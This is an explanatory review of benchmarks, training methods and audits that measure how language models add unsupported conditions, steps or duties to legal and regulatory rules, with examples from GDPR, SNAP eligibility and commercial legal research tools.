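The benchmark uses 172 real documents and 150 synthetic ones. The real documents are 65 Chinese national standards on hydrogen, 31 parts of the US Code of Federal Regulations and 76 EU regulations. The researchers could not get the full text of all the Chinese standards, so they reconstructed some of them from public metadata and clause structures. For those documents, the benchmark can test whether a model stayed faithful to its input, but not whether it described the official standard correctly.

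All the models date from 2024. Larger ones made fewer errors, with error rates of 22% for the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 and 14% for the 72-billion version. The rates were 16% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 18% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Models from late 2026 would probably do better, so the method for separating kinds of detail error is more useful today than the rates.

### Training on answers that differ in one detail

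Liu and colleagues also developed DetailDPO, a way of training models to make fewer such errors. It builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which a model learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. DPO adjusts the model to reduce this quantity:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right)\right]$$

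The prompt is $x$, the preferred answer is $y_w$ and the rejected one is $y_l$. The model in training assigns probabilities $\pi_\theta$, and a frozen reference model assigns $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The function $\sigma$ (not the scope of a rule here) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a scaling constant. The quantity falls when the model in training assigns a higher probability to the preferred answer, relative to the rejected one, than the reference model does.

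The two answers in a DetailDPO training pair differ in a single detail. For example, the rejected answer might change a limit of 70 MPa to 80, or "shall" to "should". Answers in an ordinary pair may differ in length, style and content, so the model gets little information about which difference matters. In DetailDPO, everything before the changed detail is identical and cancels out of the calculation, so most of the learning concerns the detail. The researchers found that the training signal was 3.8 times as large at the details as elsewhere, compared with 1.1 times for ordinary pairs.

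Training on 10,000 such pairs reduced the 7-billion-parameter model's overall error rate from 28% to 11%, compared with 15% for ordinary DPO. Errors in conditions fell from 26% to 10%, compared with 13% for ordinary DPO. The training also reduced errors on other kinds of text, from 26% to 15% on company financial filings and from 24% to 14% on clinical guidelines.

This evidence has little bearing on whether models add conditions to rules that have none. To create a wrong condition for a rejected answer, the procedure altered or dropped an existing one. It did not insert a condition into an unconditional rule. The model therefore learned to keep the conditions in a text and state them correctly, which mainly guards against omission. In principle, a model trained only on examples of missing conditions could become more likely to add unsupported ones. A straightforward extension would include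 pairs in which the preferred answer gives an unconditional rule and the rejected answer adds a condition to it.

### Partly supported answers to legal questions

Franzone and colleagues collected legal answers in September 2026 to build reward models, which score a model's answers so that developers can train it to give better ones. This training needs many reliably labelled answers. They prompted four open models to answer 100 expert-written questions using only passages from the Victorian Criminal Charge Book, a reference work on criminal law in Victoria, Australia.

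The judge model's instructions use the label "partially supported" for an answer with an unsupported secondary claim. In their example, which is close to an addition, the source text allows a tenant to end a lease only after giving written notice. The answer repeats this correctly, then adds that the landlord must pay damages.

Franzone and colleagues do not report how many answers were labelled partly supported. Of the 1,139 responses that attempted an answer, 86% were fully supported. The rest were partly supported, had an unsupported main conclusion or contradicted the passages, so at most about 14% were partly supported.

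Even that ceiling is probably too high for cases in which the model had the relevant rule. The researchers removed the supporting passage from half the prompts to test whether the models would decline to answer. The reported refusal rates suggest that about a fifth of the attempted answers came from those prompts, where any substantive answer was likely to lack support. The ceiling also cannot be compared directly with Mohammadi's instructed rates of 2% and 8%, which count parts of answers.

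Irrelevant passages made the answers worse. When the models saw only the passage they needed, 67.2% of their responses were fully supported, correct and complete. When the researchers added nine passages on similar subjects, chosen by software that compares meaning, the figure fell to between 54.5% and 57.5%. This was partly because the models declined to answer more often. Among attempted answers, the share that met all three standards fell from about 83% to between 77% and 79%. Incorrect and incomplete answers also count as failures, so unsupported additions may explain only some of the drop.

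The researchers then used DPO to train Ministral-8B, a small model from Mistral, to judge answers. They tested it on pairs of answers from a general benchmark. When the source material was insufficient, the trained model correctly chose the refusal to answer in 78% of pairs, up from 30%. It chose the more faithful of two answers to a question in 80% of pairs, up from 74%, a difference of about three pairs. For pairs of summaries, the figure was 56.8% both before and after training, only slightly better than guessing, so the training did not improve the model's ability to notice unsupported material in a summary.

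Results look better on the researchers' own legal benchmark, where accuracy rose from 59% to 85%. But faithfulness was the deciding factor in only 24 of its 280 pairs, and most of the others depended on whether the model should have answered at all. The study also tested only how well the models judged answers, so it does not show that a model trained with these judges would make fewer additions.

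### Attaching every claim to an article

Another approach changes the form of the answer. In *Citation-Closure Retrieval and Per-Rule Attribution for Real-World Regulatory Compliance Question Answering*, Ju and Lee (2026) made models list each governing article and put every claim under the article it came from before writing a final answer. This format leaves no place for a claim that doesn't come from an article. Their main test has 231 questions about Korean rules on government research funding, which are spread across statutes, decrees, notices and a manual.

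They compared this format with free-form answers that ended in a list of citations, and used the same method to find the documents for both. *Precision* is the share of the model's claims that match the reference answer, and *recall* is the share of the reference answer's claims that the model gives.

| | Precision, free-form | Precision, by article | Recall, free-form | Recall, by article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
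| Qwen3.5-4B | 31.3% | 40.9% | 49.4% | 39.6% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 36.1% | 43.2% | 51.3% | 47.4% |

Both models made fewer surplus claims when they had to sort their claims by article, but they also left out more of what the reference answer contained. The smaller model gained about ten points of precision and lost about ten of recall. The larger model gained seven points of precision and lost only four of recall.

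An answer can include a genuine point of law that the reference answer omits, so a surplus claim is not necessarily an addition. Ju and Lee also give half credit for "partial" matches but, unlike Franzone and colleagues, they use the word for a claim that lacks a condition, an exception or a numerical limit, so a partial match is an omission.

In a further test with the larger model, Ju and Lee skipped the search and supplied only the correct articles. Precision was 47.5% for free-form answers and 50% for answers organised by article. They then added articles that were one citation away from the correct ones. The question and the governing law stayed the same, but precision fell to 40.7% for free-form answers and 47.2% for answers organised by article. Some of the new surplus claims were probably provisions carried over from the neighbouring articles. Organising answers by article seems to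 reduce this problem somewhat.

The two formats also came with different instructions, so the format may not account for all of the improvement. In the Korean test, the instructions for answers organised by article required the model to look for exceptions whenever the question left the circumstances open, and included a template with a place for an exception. This difference is especially relevant to clean rules.

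The template's space for exceptions helps when a rule has one. Under the Korean rules, for example, a research institution needs government approval to change its budget for work with an overseas partner, unless the amount changes only because of exchange rates. The model reported that exception correctly. When a rule has no exception, the template still has a space for one. The instructions prohibited invented content, but Ju and Lee did not measure how often the model invented an exception anyway.

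A smaller test on HIPAA, the American health-privacy rules, used the opposite approach. The model could mention an exception only if the cited rule contained one, and it was instructed not to search for exceptions when the text had none. The article format raised the F1 score for claims from 58.3% to 72.4% for the smaller model and from 66.4% to 73.9% for the larger one. The corresponding gains in the Korean test were two and three points.

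The comparison does not isolate the effect of the instruction about exceptions, because the HIPAA rules have a simpler structure and the prompt also told the model to cite as few rules as possible. A direct test would give a model the same clean rules with each instruction and count the exceptions it invented.

### Rights without conditions

Rules that models translate into computer code also have set places for conditions and exceptions. *Can Legislation Be Made Machine-Readable in PROLEG?* gives another example of an imported condition. In its GDPR rules, the model made the ability to demonstrate consent part of the main rule on consent, although that requirement comes from a separate article. The researchers thought that paraphrasing had added further ambiguity, and they plan to tell the model to keep the regulation's own wording.

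*GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification* (Nguyen, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to providing evidence about clean rules. A model received an article of the GDPR and wrote a short scenario, a list of facts and a "rule tree" that set out the article's conditions and exceptions. The models did well on rules with explicit triggers but had trouble with absolute rights, narrow exceptions and the difference between a right and the procedure that protects it.

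An absolute right is a rule without conditions, so we would expect models to handle it poorly if they tend to add conditions to such rules. However, Nguyen and colleagues give no error rates for these failures and do not separate additions from omissions. Their evidence supports the possibility that models add conditions, but it does not show how common the problem is.

Their method does make the effect of one extra condition easy to see. Under the GDPR, people can object to direct marketing at any time without giving a reason. For some other kinds of processing, they must have grounds relating to their particular situation. Suppose a model adds that requirement to the rule tree for direct marketing, and the scenario describes someone who asks a company to stop sending advertisements but gives no reason. The list of facts then contains no personal grounds. Because the software treats any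 missing fact as not established, it would conclude that this person has no right to object.

Automated checks might not stop such an error. In Nguyen and colleagues' system, four other AI agents score each example out of 100 for its scenario, format, logic and law, and examples that average above 70 go to human reviewers. The faulty rule tree is realistic, well formed and logically consistent. If it scored 90 for each of those qualities and 20 for law, it would average 72.5 and pass, and the human reviewers would have to notice that the GDPR does not contain the condition.

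## Benchmarks in which the model must find or recall the rule

People who ask a chatbot about a rule often do not paste in its text, so the model must recall the rule or search for it. The benchmarks below test models under these conditions, but none counts added conditions or steps separately. The closest evidence comes from a single question about food assistance in the United States, which older models answered by citing a savings limit that most states had dropped.

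### More claims than the reference answer

Majithia and colleagues built CitizenQuery-UK, a benchmark of 22,066 question-answer pairs, from GOV.UK. In their results from February 2026, seven models answered 7,355 questions each, and four ChatGPT models answered a sample of 500. The models had no documents or search tool. The prompt included a description of the person asking, with their age and region, and an instruction to give a "concise, factual response".

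A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, split each answer into atomic claims. It then judged whether the benchmark's expected answer supported each claim. If the expected answer contains $K$ facts, the model's answer contains $\hat{K}$ claims, and $S$ of those claims have support, then precision $P$, recall $R$ and the combined score are

$$P = \frac{S}{\hat{K}}, \qquad R = \min\left(\frac{S}{K},\, 1\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

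A separate measure of verbosity is the number of claims in the answer minus the number of facts in the reference:

$$\Delta K = \hat{K} - K$$

Suppose the expected answer has eight facts and a model makes ten claims, six of them supported. Precision is 60%, recall is 75%, F1@K is 0.67 and $\Delta K$ is +2.

When the prompt contained no sample answers, every model made more claims on average than the reference, despite the request for a concise reply. The average $\Delta K$ ranged from +5.40 for Google's Gemini 3 Flash to +16.63 for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. The models almost never declined to answer. Kimi K2 declined most often, at a rate of 1.37%.

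Many of the extra claims are probably true. An expected answer averages about 500 characters, and the GOV.UK page behind it usually contains much more. For example, one expected answer includes an instruction for a learner driver to pay a fee for the theory test, but not the amount. If a model added the correct amount, the judge should mark that extra claim as unsupported.

Majithia and colleagues chose short expected answers over whole pages because a GOV.UK page often sets conditions for different readers, such as people under 18 or people without British citizenship. A judge model given the whole page would have to work out which conditions apply to the person asking. Short expected answers make grading easier, but if one leaves out a condition that is on the page, a model that states the condition appears to have added it.

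Some expected answers are also muddled. In one, financial help from the tax office typically takes three weeks but "can take up to 10 days" for people who give their bank details. The wording makes the quicker route sound like a cause of delay.

An answer with a low $\Delta K$ can still contain additions. If a model leaves out two facts and invents two conditions, its $\Delta K$ is zero.

### How 21 claims can rest on eight facts

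Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the longest answers relative to the reference, yet it had the highest average F1@K of any model (0.873) and a median of 0.923. A rough calculation shows why this combination is odd. If recall is 1, the formula for F1@K can be rearranged to give precision:

$$P = \frac{F_1}{2 - F_1} = \frac{0.923}{1.077} \approx 0.857$$

With lower recall, precision would have to be higher to produce the same score, so 0.857 is the minimum.

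Majithia and colleagues do not report the average number of facts in an expected answer. If it is eight, an answer with 16.63 more claims than that has about 25, and the judge would have marked 85.7% of them, or about 21, as supported by those eight facts. If each fact had supported only one claim, precision would have been 8 in 25, or 32%, and F1@K would have been about 0.48.

The calculation is illustrative, because it combines a median score with an average length and assumes the number of facts. But that assumption makes little difference to the surplus. If the expected answer had 15 facts, about 27 of 32 claims would have support, a surplus of 12 instead of 13.

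Repetition could explain part of the surplus. A long answer may give a deadline in its opening line, in a table and in a closing summary, and the same fact supports all three claims. Majithia and colleagues saw repeated and loosely related information in Haiku's longest answers. They chose F1@K partly to penalise repetition, but the formula counts every supported claim, including repeats. An answer that made the same correct claim eight times would get full marks against a reference with eight facts. However, people who reviewed a sample of the split claims rarely found any that overlapped.

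Another possible explanation for the surplus of 13 is that the answer was split more finely than the reference. "Register the death with the local office within five days" could count as one fact in the reference and as three claims in the answer (the duty, the place and the deadline). But the splitter usually produced only two or three more items than human annotators did, which is too few to account for the surplus. The same method also split both texts, so some of the effect should cancel out.

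A lenient judge would matter most for the study of additions. A small model may mark a claim as supported because the reference covers the same subject, even if it doesn't include the specific point. Suppose the reference states that a learner needs a driver number to book a test, and an answer adds that the learner must also upload a photograph. A lenient judge might accept the claim about the photograph, which a strict judge would reject. Majithia and colleagues report only minor differences between the judge and human reviewers, but don't give an agreement rate. The published figures cannot distinguish between the three explanations. Doing so would require matching each supported claim in a set of long answers to the fact that supports it.

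On the same assumptions, three or four of the 25 claims had no support. These may include both additions and true statements that the short reference omits.

### Why shorter answers often scored worse

In a second run, Majithia and colleagues put three sample questions and answers in the prompt. Six models then made fewer claims, and five of those six got a lower average score.

| Model | ΔK, no examples | ΔK, three examples | Mean F1@K, no examples | Mean F1@K, three examples |
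|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +16.63 | +15.88 | 0.873 | 0.863 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | +14.17 | +12.48 | 0.810 | 0.820 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +11.78 | +10.24 | 0.797 | 0.754 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +8.39 | +4.98 | 0.842 | 0.797 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +6.68 | +5.72 | 0.847 | 0.840 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +5.40 | +4.77 | 0.815 | 0.803 |

Four of the five models that made more claims scored higher, and the fifth, OpenAI's o3, scored lower. Some changes are small. ChatGPT 5.2 gained one point on a sample of 500 questions, which could easily be chance.

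The formula helps to explain the pattern. If a reference has eight facts, a short answer with six claims, all supported, has a precision of 100%, a recall of 75% and an F1@K of 0.86. A long answer with 25 claims, 21 of them supported, has a precision of 84%, a recall of 100% and an F1@K of 0.91. The long answer scores higher despite its four unsupported claims.

Each addition also lowers the score less in a longer answer. One invented condition lowers the score from 1 to 0.94 in an answer with eight supported claims, but only to 0.98 in an answer with 24, although a reader who acts on the condition is equally misled.

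Shorter answers may contain fewer false claims and still lose marks for what they leave out, so their lower scores are not evidence that they are less accurate. Majithia and colleagues reasonably count missing information as a failure, since a person asking about benefits needs to know all the steps. But a developer who used F1@K alone to choose between two prompts could pick the one that produces more unsupported additions.

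### Deadlines attached to the wrong law

How well a model recalls a rule depends heavily on which law contains it. Alrajeh's July 2026 comparison of the GDPR with Saudi Arabia's Personal Data Protection Law (PDPL) shows a very large gap between the two. There are 60 questions on each law, including the trap questions described earlier. Of the others, 24 ask which article governs a subject, such as transfers of data abroad. Another 18 ask whether a given article governs a given subject, and half of these name the wrong article. Each question is in both Arabic and English, and the models had to answer from memory.

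| | Correct article, GDPR | Correct article, PDPL | Fabricated citation, all GDPR questions | Fabricated citation, all PDPL questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Super | 100% | 13% | 2% | 53% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 7% | 8% | 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 40% | 0% | 42% |

The first two columns cover only the questions that ask for the governing article. On these, the models fabricated 60% to 77% of their PDPL citations, compared with 0% to 6% for the GDPR. The fabricated citations usually point to a real article on a different subject.

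The language of the question made no consistent difference. When the correct answer was that no such article existed, models fabricated one in 30% of their English replies and 31% of their Arabic ones.

Some of the trap questions come closer to measuring additions. The Saudi law leaves some deadlines to its implementing regulations, including the 72 hours for reporting a data breach. Six of nine replies about such deadlines attributed them to an article of the law itself, but with so few replies the true rate could be anywhere from about 30% to over 90%.

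The deadline is real, so a company that followed the answer would still report on time. But its compliance documents would cite the wrong article, and it might not notice if the regulations changed.

Other traps concern rights that the GDPR grants and, according to Alrajeh, the PDPL does not, such as the right to move personal data from one service to another. A model that names a PDPL article for this right has added a right to the law. In 15 replies to such questions, no model cited the right's GDPR article number. The fabricated citations used PDPL article numbers, which makes them harder for a non-expert to spot.

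Alrajeh also included overstated duties, such as a requirement that every organisation appoint a data protection officer "without exception". These would be useful for measuring strengthening, but there are no separate results for them.

The models gave a confidence score with each answer, and 91% of the fabricated citations scored 0.8 or more, so hiding every answer below 0.8 would still leave nine out of ten of them. Fabricated citations had an average confidence of 0.91, against 0.95 for correct answers. Alrajeh recommends checking each cited article against the official text before the user sees it. The check would have to compare the article's subject with the claim, because most of the wrongly cited articles do exist.

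These figures describe free models, and one of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had its reasoning mode turned off. Daily limits on the free services cut the planned 720 replies to 372, only 55 of them from Gemini. The gap between the two laws is far too large to be due to chance. The likely reason is that the GDPR appears much more often in training data, although the study did not test this.

### A savings limit that most states had dropped

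In August and September 2025, Propel, which makes an app for people who receive food assistance, asked 44 models the same question: "I have $10,000 in the bank, can I be eligible for SNAP?" SNAP, the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program, is the main food assistance programme in the United States. Propel's *AI Models Are Getting Dramatically Better at Complex Policy Questions* compares the replies of models released over about 18 months.

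Federal SNAP rules limited a household's savings to $3,000, or $4,500 if the household included an elderly or disabled person. But under an option called broad-based categorical eligibility, states can let a household qualify for SNAP because it qualifies for another state benefit, which can be as minor as a brochure. Most states have used this option to remove the savings limit for most applicants.

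GPT-3.5 replied that $10,000 "may make you ineligible for SNAP, as there are asset limits for the program". Models from mid-2024 mentioned that some states had removed the limit, but their answers were vague and sometimes gave outdated amounts. The best models in the test, including GPT-5, o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, explained that the answer depended on the state and named 13 states that still had a limit. Some added that Nebraska's limit was $25,000, so a person with $10,000 could still qualify there.

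For someone in California, GPT-3.5's reply adds a limit that is part of the default federal rules but that the state does not apply to most people. Propel thought many readers would conclude that they need not bother to apply. The same reply is correct for someone in Texas, which does have a limit. An evaluator could also call the error an omission, because the model gave the federal rule without saying that states can depart from it. The right label depends on whether the reference text is the federal rule or the rule in the reader's state.

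The correct general answer needs qualifications, so the test does not show how models handle a rule that applies everywhere without them. The test also has only one question, and Propel used Claude Opus 4.1, which it ranked among the best performers, to help analyse the replies. The quoted answers still clearly show a large change from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.

An earlier set of 25 test cases, in Propel's *Building a SNAP LLM eval*, comes closer to comparing clean and qualified rules. It describes a person with no income and $10,000 in savings, once in Texas and once in California, and asks the model to reply "yes", "no" or "refuse". The expected answer is "no" for Texas and "yes" for California. Answering "no" for California applies a limit that the state does not have, while answering "yes" for Texas overlooks a real one.

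Models made both errors. OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini and o3 Mini were right about Texas, but all the OpenAI models either refused or answered "no" for California. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right about California and wrong about Texas. Testing only one of the states would have made one of these companies' models look better than it was. The test used a single pair of questions with one-word answers, so the results don't show how common each error is.

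In another case in the set, a SNAP recipient in California has just been hired, and their official notice gives no income level at which they must report a change. They do not have to report the new job until their next scheduled report or renewal. Of the models tested, only OpenAI's o1 chose that answer. The other options were to report immediately, to report after the first pay cheque, or that it depends. A model that chose either of the first two would have added a step that the rule does not yet require of this person.

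### Rechecking the states in 2026

Propel's list of 13 states was already out of date when the test began. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA), which oversees SNAP, publishes a chart of states that use the option, *Broad-Based Categorical Eligibility* (2025). Alaska does not appear in the April edition, but by August USDA listed it with no limit on assets. The models that named Alaska therefore told people there about a limit the state had dropped, and Propel marked their answers correct because its list contained the same mistake.

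The June edition of the chart for the following year, USDA's *Broad-Based Categorical Eligibility* (2026), implies that 12 states had a savings limit. Five of them used the option but kept a limit:

| State | Limit in June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Arkansas | $5,500 for up to 12 months, then the federal limits |
| Idaho | $5,000 |
| Indiana | $5,000 |
| Nebraska | $25,000 in liquid assets |
| Texas | $5,000, with special treatment of vehicles |

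The other seven states (Kansas, Mississippi, Missouri, South Dakota, Tennessee, Utah and Wyoming) were not on the chart, so the ordinary federal limits applied. Since Nebraska's limit is above $10,000, the savings in Propel's question would have been a barrier in 11 states.

Indiana's entry soon changed, because a law passed by the Indiana General Assembly (2026) ended the state's use of the option from 1 July. The public radio station WBOI (2026) reported that the federal limits would replace the state's $5,000 limit. The Congressional Research Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP)* gives the basic federal limit as $3,000 for fiscal year 2027. A model that recalled the June chart would still be right that Indiana had a limit but would give the wrong amount.

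The chart changed again in November. *What is broad-based categorical eligibility for SNAP?* (Paluzzi, 2026) reports that the 18 November edition lists 44 state agencies and omits Indiana. The June edition listed 46, so Indiana's omission alone does not explain the fall. An evaluator repeating the test in December 2026 would have to start from the November chart and check each state's current rules.

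On 10 November, USDA proposed to end the option altogether. Hooson (2026), in *New SNAP rule could see 6.3 million people lose benefits*, reports the department's estimate of how many people would lose automatic eligibility. The proposal is not in force and is open for comment until 10 December. If USDA adopts it, most applicants in every state will face the federal limits. That would make GPT-5's list of states obsolete and GPT-3.5's warning, which was wrong for most people in 2025, roughly right.

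### Checklists that do not count additions

The most recent results on SNAP come from Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026), which has 459 scenarios from all 50 states and two territories. Policy experts validated the marking criteria for each scenario, 2,931 in total. A model's score is the share of criteria that its answers meet. Published scores use 230 of the scenarios. In October 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 76.93%.

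In a study published in June, Vals AI tested models with and without web search, and with and without a conversation. In the conversations, another model, GPT-5.5, played the person asking for help. The average scores were:

| | No web search | Web search |
|---|---|---|
| Single reply | 28.2% | 32.7% |
| Conversation | 52.7% | 58.4% |

Conversation raised the average score by 24.5 points, and web search alone raised it by 4.5. Two models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast, did slightly worse with search than without it, both in single replies and in conversations. Web access does not guarantee that a model finds and uses the right rule.

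Vals AI attributes the gain from conversation to follow-up questions, which let a model learn about the person's circumstances as a caseworker would. This makes sense for SNAP, where the rules depend on income, household and state. It also suggests that a model could ask which state someone lives in before mentioning a savings limit, so that it doesn't add one that doesn't apply there.

The one published conversation suggests a second explanation. In it, the simulated client asks the questions, not the model. The client had received a list of five points, such as "Mention notice period before benefits are expunged", and it asked how the notice would arrive. The points look like marking criteria, and the answer was marked on five criteria. If other conversations worked the same way, some of the gain came from the client steering the model towards the listed points. The extra turns also give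 a model more room to cover them.

The sample is about how long benefits stay on a payment card in Missouri after a person stops being eligible. According to the notes given to the simulated client, Missouri removes benefits 274 days after it issues them, whether or not the person has used the card. The model could not find the state's policy, so it described two methods that federal rules allow. Under one, even a $1 purchase restarts the 274 days.

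The reader therefore got a conditional answer to a question that has a simple one. It would be harsh to call this an addition, because the response included a clear caveat about not knowing which method Missouri used, along with advice to spend each deposit within nine months, which is safe under both methods. Presenting the $1 purchase as a way to keep the money under Missouri's rules would have added an exception that could have caused the client to lose their benefits.

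The answer also covered a separate summer programme, ways to contact the agency and the right to a hearing. It met three of the five criteria. All five points on the client's list are things to include, and Vals AI describes no deduction for unsupported claims, so an answer that met every criterion and then invented a step would apparently score 100%. An addition would lower the score only if it contradicted something a criterion required, or if the judge model penalised it anyway.

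That judge, Claude Opus 4.7, agreed with the experts on 80.6% of 124 criteria. When they disagreed, it was more often too strict, failing 15 criteria that the experts had passed and passing seven that they had failed. These figures measure how well it recognises required content, not whether it would notice an invented condition.

The scores therefore mainly measure missing or incorrect content. Vals AI found that models struggled with local procedures, recent policy changes and questions that combine several rules. Complicated rules do seem to produce more missed criteria, but the benchmark cannot show whether models add more unsupported content to simple rules. It could begin to test this by including negative criteria, such as "Does not claim that a purchase restarts the 274 days in Missouri", and scoring them separately.

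## Audits and reported errors from systems in use

Benchmarks use questions that researchers set, and many test a model without the search tools and instructions of a finished product. Audits and news reports cover systems that lawyers, businesses and the public have used. They include clear cases of additions. In one, Google's search results repeated a false filing requirement from a company's blog. But few of these audits and reports count additions separately from other errors.

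### Commercial legal research tools in 2024

American lawyers can pay for tools that search a legal database and write an answer from what they find. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested three of these tools on 202 legal questions in spring 2024: LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. The companies had promoted retrieval as a way to avoid hallucinations or reduce them to nearly zero.

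The researchers registered their questions publicly before the tests, so they could not pick questions that produced the worst answers. Eighty questions were general research questions, 70 concerned particular jurisdictions or changes in the law, 30 asked for simple facts, and 22 contained a false premise. People with legal expertise graded every answer by hand. Another grader, who had only the written criteria, regraded 48 answers and agreed with the original grade on 85.4% of them.

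An answer counted as *hallucinated* if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support the claim. It was *incomplete* if the tool declined to answer, missed the point of the question or gave its key claims without citations. An *accurate* answer was correct and had valid citations.

| | Accurate | Hallucinated | Incomplete | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | Over 1 in 6 | 18% | 219 words |
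| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 1 in 3 | 25% | 350 words |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | Over 1 in 6 | 62% | 175 words |

Ask Practical Law AI gave a complete answer to only 38% of the questions, and nearly half of those answers were hallucinated, although it looks as reliable as Lexis+ AI in the second column. Westlaw's tool wrote the longest answers. Magesh and colleagues point out that longer answers contain more statements that could be false and take lawyers longer to check.

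An answer that invented a condition would count as hallucinated under these definitions, but so would one that reported the opposite of what a court ruled, and the rates combine both kinds of error. Most omissions would not count, because the graders marked an incomplete answer as correct if everything it did say was right. The audit therefore cannot show whether the tools more often added to the law or left parts of it out.

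One of its examples is clearly an addition. Rule 4007 of the bankruptcy rules sets deadlines for asking a court to decide whether a particular debt survives bankruptcy. Westlaw's tool answered that a paragraph of the rule makes these deadlines jurisdictional, meaning that a court could not hear a late request. The rule has no such paragraph. The claim is also probably wrong, because the Supreme Court held in *Kontrick v. Ryan* (2004) that deadlines under a related rule were not jurisdictional. A creditor's lawyer who believed the answer might abandon a late request that the court could still hear. Checking that Rule 4007 exists would not reveal the error, so the lawyer would have to read the rule.

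The rates are now history. Westlaw's tool appeared to run on GPT-4, and much stronger models have replaced it since.

### Legal retrieval systems in 2026

*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, August 2026) counts both the faulty answers and the faulty claims in each answer. It analyses eight systems built for research, each of which paired one of four language models with one of two search methods. The search method was either BM25, which finds passages that share words with the question, or E5, which finds passages with a similar meaning.

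The systems answered 149 questions in English on the GDPR and 168 in French on Luxembourg's civil code. The researchers then tested six of the systems on 142 new questions from an outside legal expert, half on each law. The table gives the share of answers with at least one hallucinated claim, defined as a claim that the evidence contradicts or does not support.

| | GDPR | Civil code | GDPR, expert's questions | Civil code, expert's questions |
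|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 + GPT-5 | 20.1% | 8.3% | 22.5% | 33.8% |
| E5 + GPT-5 | 36.2% | 22.0% | 18.3% | 25.4% |
| BM25 + GPT-4 | 30.9% | 15.5% | 18.3% | 9.9% |
| E5 + GPT-4 | 20.1% | 9.5% | 4.2% | 8.5% |
| BM25 + Llama 3.1 8B | 29.5% | 45.8% | 42.3% | 40.8% |
| E5 + Llama 3.1 8B | 48.3% | 32.1% | 25.4% | 33.8% |

Das and colleagues name BM25 with GPT-5 as the most reliable system overall. On the expert's questions, however, E5 with GPT-4 did better on both laws, and the GPT-5 system's rate on the civil code was four times as high as on the original questions. The small Llama model usually did worst.

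The typical faulty answer was mostly right. Across all eight systems and both laws, about 61% of the faulty answers to the original questions contained a single hallucinated claim. Even GPT-5, however, produced one answer with eight such claims and another with nine. The researchers call the number of hallucinated claims in an answer its "severity", but it does not measure harm.

A low error rate per claim can still leave errors in many answers. On the GDPR, BM25 with GPT-5 averaged about 18 claims per answer, and 1.5% of them were hallucinated. E5 with GPT-4 averaged about seven claims per answer, and 3% were hallucinated. In both systems, one answer in five contained an error.

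Most additions are unsupported by the law rather than contradicted by it, so it would be useful to know how many of these claims fall into each group. Das and colleagues publish a stricter rate that counts only contradictions. By their definitions, it can never be higher than the overall rate, yet it is higher in five of the 16 results on the original questions. For BM25 with GPT-5 on the civil code, the overall rate is 8.3% and the stricter rate is 16.6%. The two rates were probably calculated from different comparisons, so subtracting one from the other does not give the share of unsupported claims. The overall rates may also be too low.

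Some of the questions were worded in a way that could lead a system to add a requirement. One asked how the GDPR requires organisations to submit their assessments and safeguards to a public registry. The GDPR contains no such duty, but many of the systems answered as if it did. The expert's set included 26 GDPR questions with false premises. E5 with GPT-4 gave faulty answers to three of them, BM25 with GPT-5 to eight, and BM25 with Llama to 14. Like answers to the trap questions described earlier, these errors are only weak evidence that models add duties unprompted.

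Das and colleagues also suggest that questions about procedure and institutional responsibilities encourage broad explanations that go beyond the documents. That would fit the pattern of invented steps, but the evidence for it is weak, because questions of the kind a civil officer might ask produced more faulty answers than legal experts' questions in only nine of 16 comparisons.

The results show that retrieval had not eliminated unsupported legal claims in systems much newer than those of early 2024. The study did not test commercial products, so its results do not update the Stanford rates for Lexis or Westlaw. Its newest model, GPT-5, also dates from 2025.

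### A filing duty that Pennsylvania does not have

In May 2026, the legal news site Above the Law reported that Google was telling lawyers about a nonexistent disclosure rule. Readers can trace the error through three documents.

The earliest is the Pennsylvania Bar Association and Philadelphia Bar Association's *Joint Formal Opinion 2024-200* (2024), on the ethics of using AI in legal work. Of its 12 conclusions, 11 set out what lawyers "must" do, but the one on transparency advises only that they "should be transparent with clients, colleagues, and the courts". According to a closing note, the whole opinion is advisory and binds no court. The opinion also describes a disclosure duty that one federal judge in eastern Pennsylvania had imposed on people filing documents in that judge's court.

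In a blog post titled *2025 State Bar Guidance on Legal AI* (2025), Paxton, a company that sells an AI legal assistant, wrote that Pennsylvania "mandates explicit disclosure of AI use in all court submissions", with effect from August 2024. It gave no source. The post turns the "should" in the bar associations' opinion into a mandate, extends it to every filing and adds a start date that the opinion does not contain. In the same post, Paxton advises law firms to check legal summaries against primary sources.

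The last is Google's AI-generated summary, which appears above the ordinary search results. Above the Law's *Google's AI Summary Invents State Ethics Rules* describes two searches. For "Pennsylvania AI disclosure lawyers", the summary listed mandatory disclosure in court filings as a key development. When the search also included "August 2024", the summary matched Paxton's post word for word from "mandates" to "submissions", and called transparency "a mandatory filing requirement". Google listed the post among its sources.

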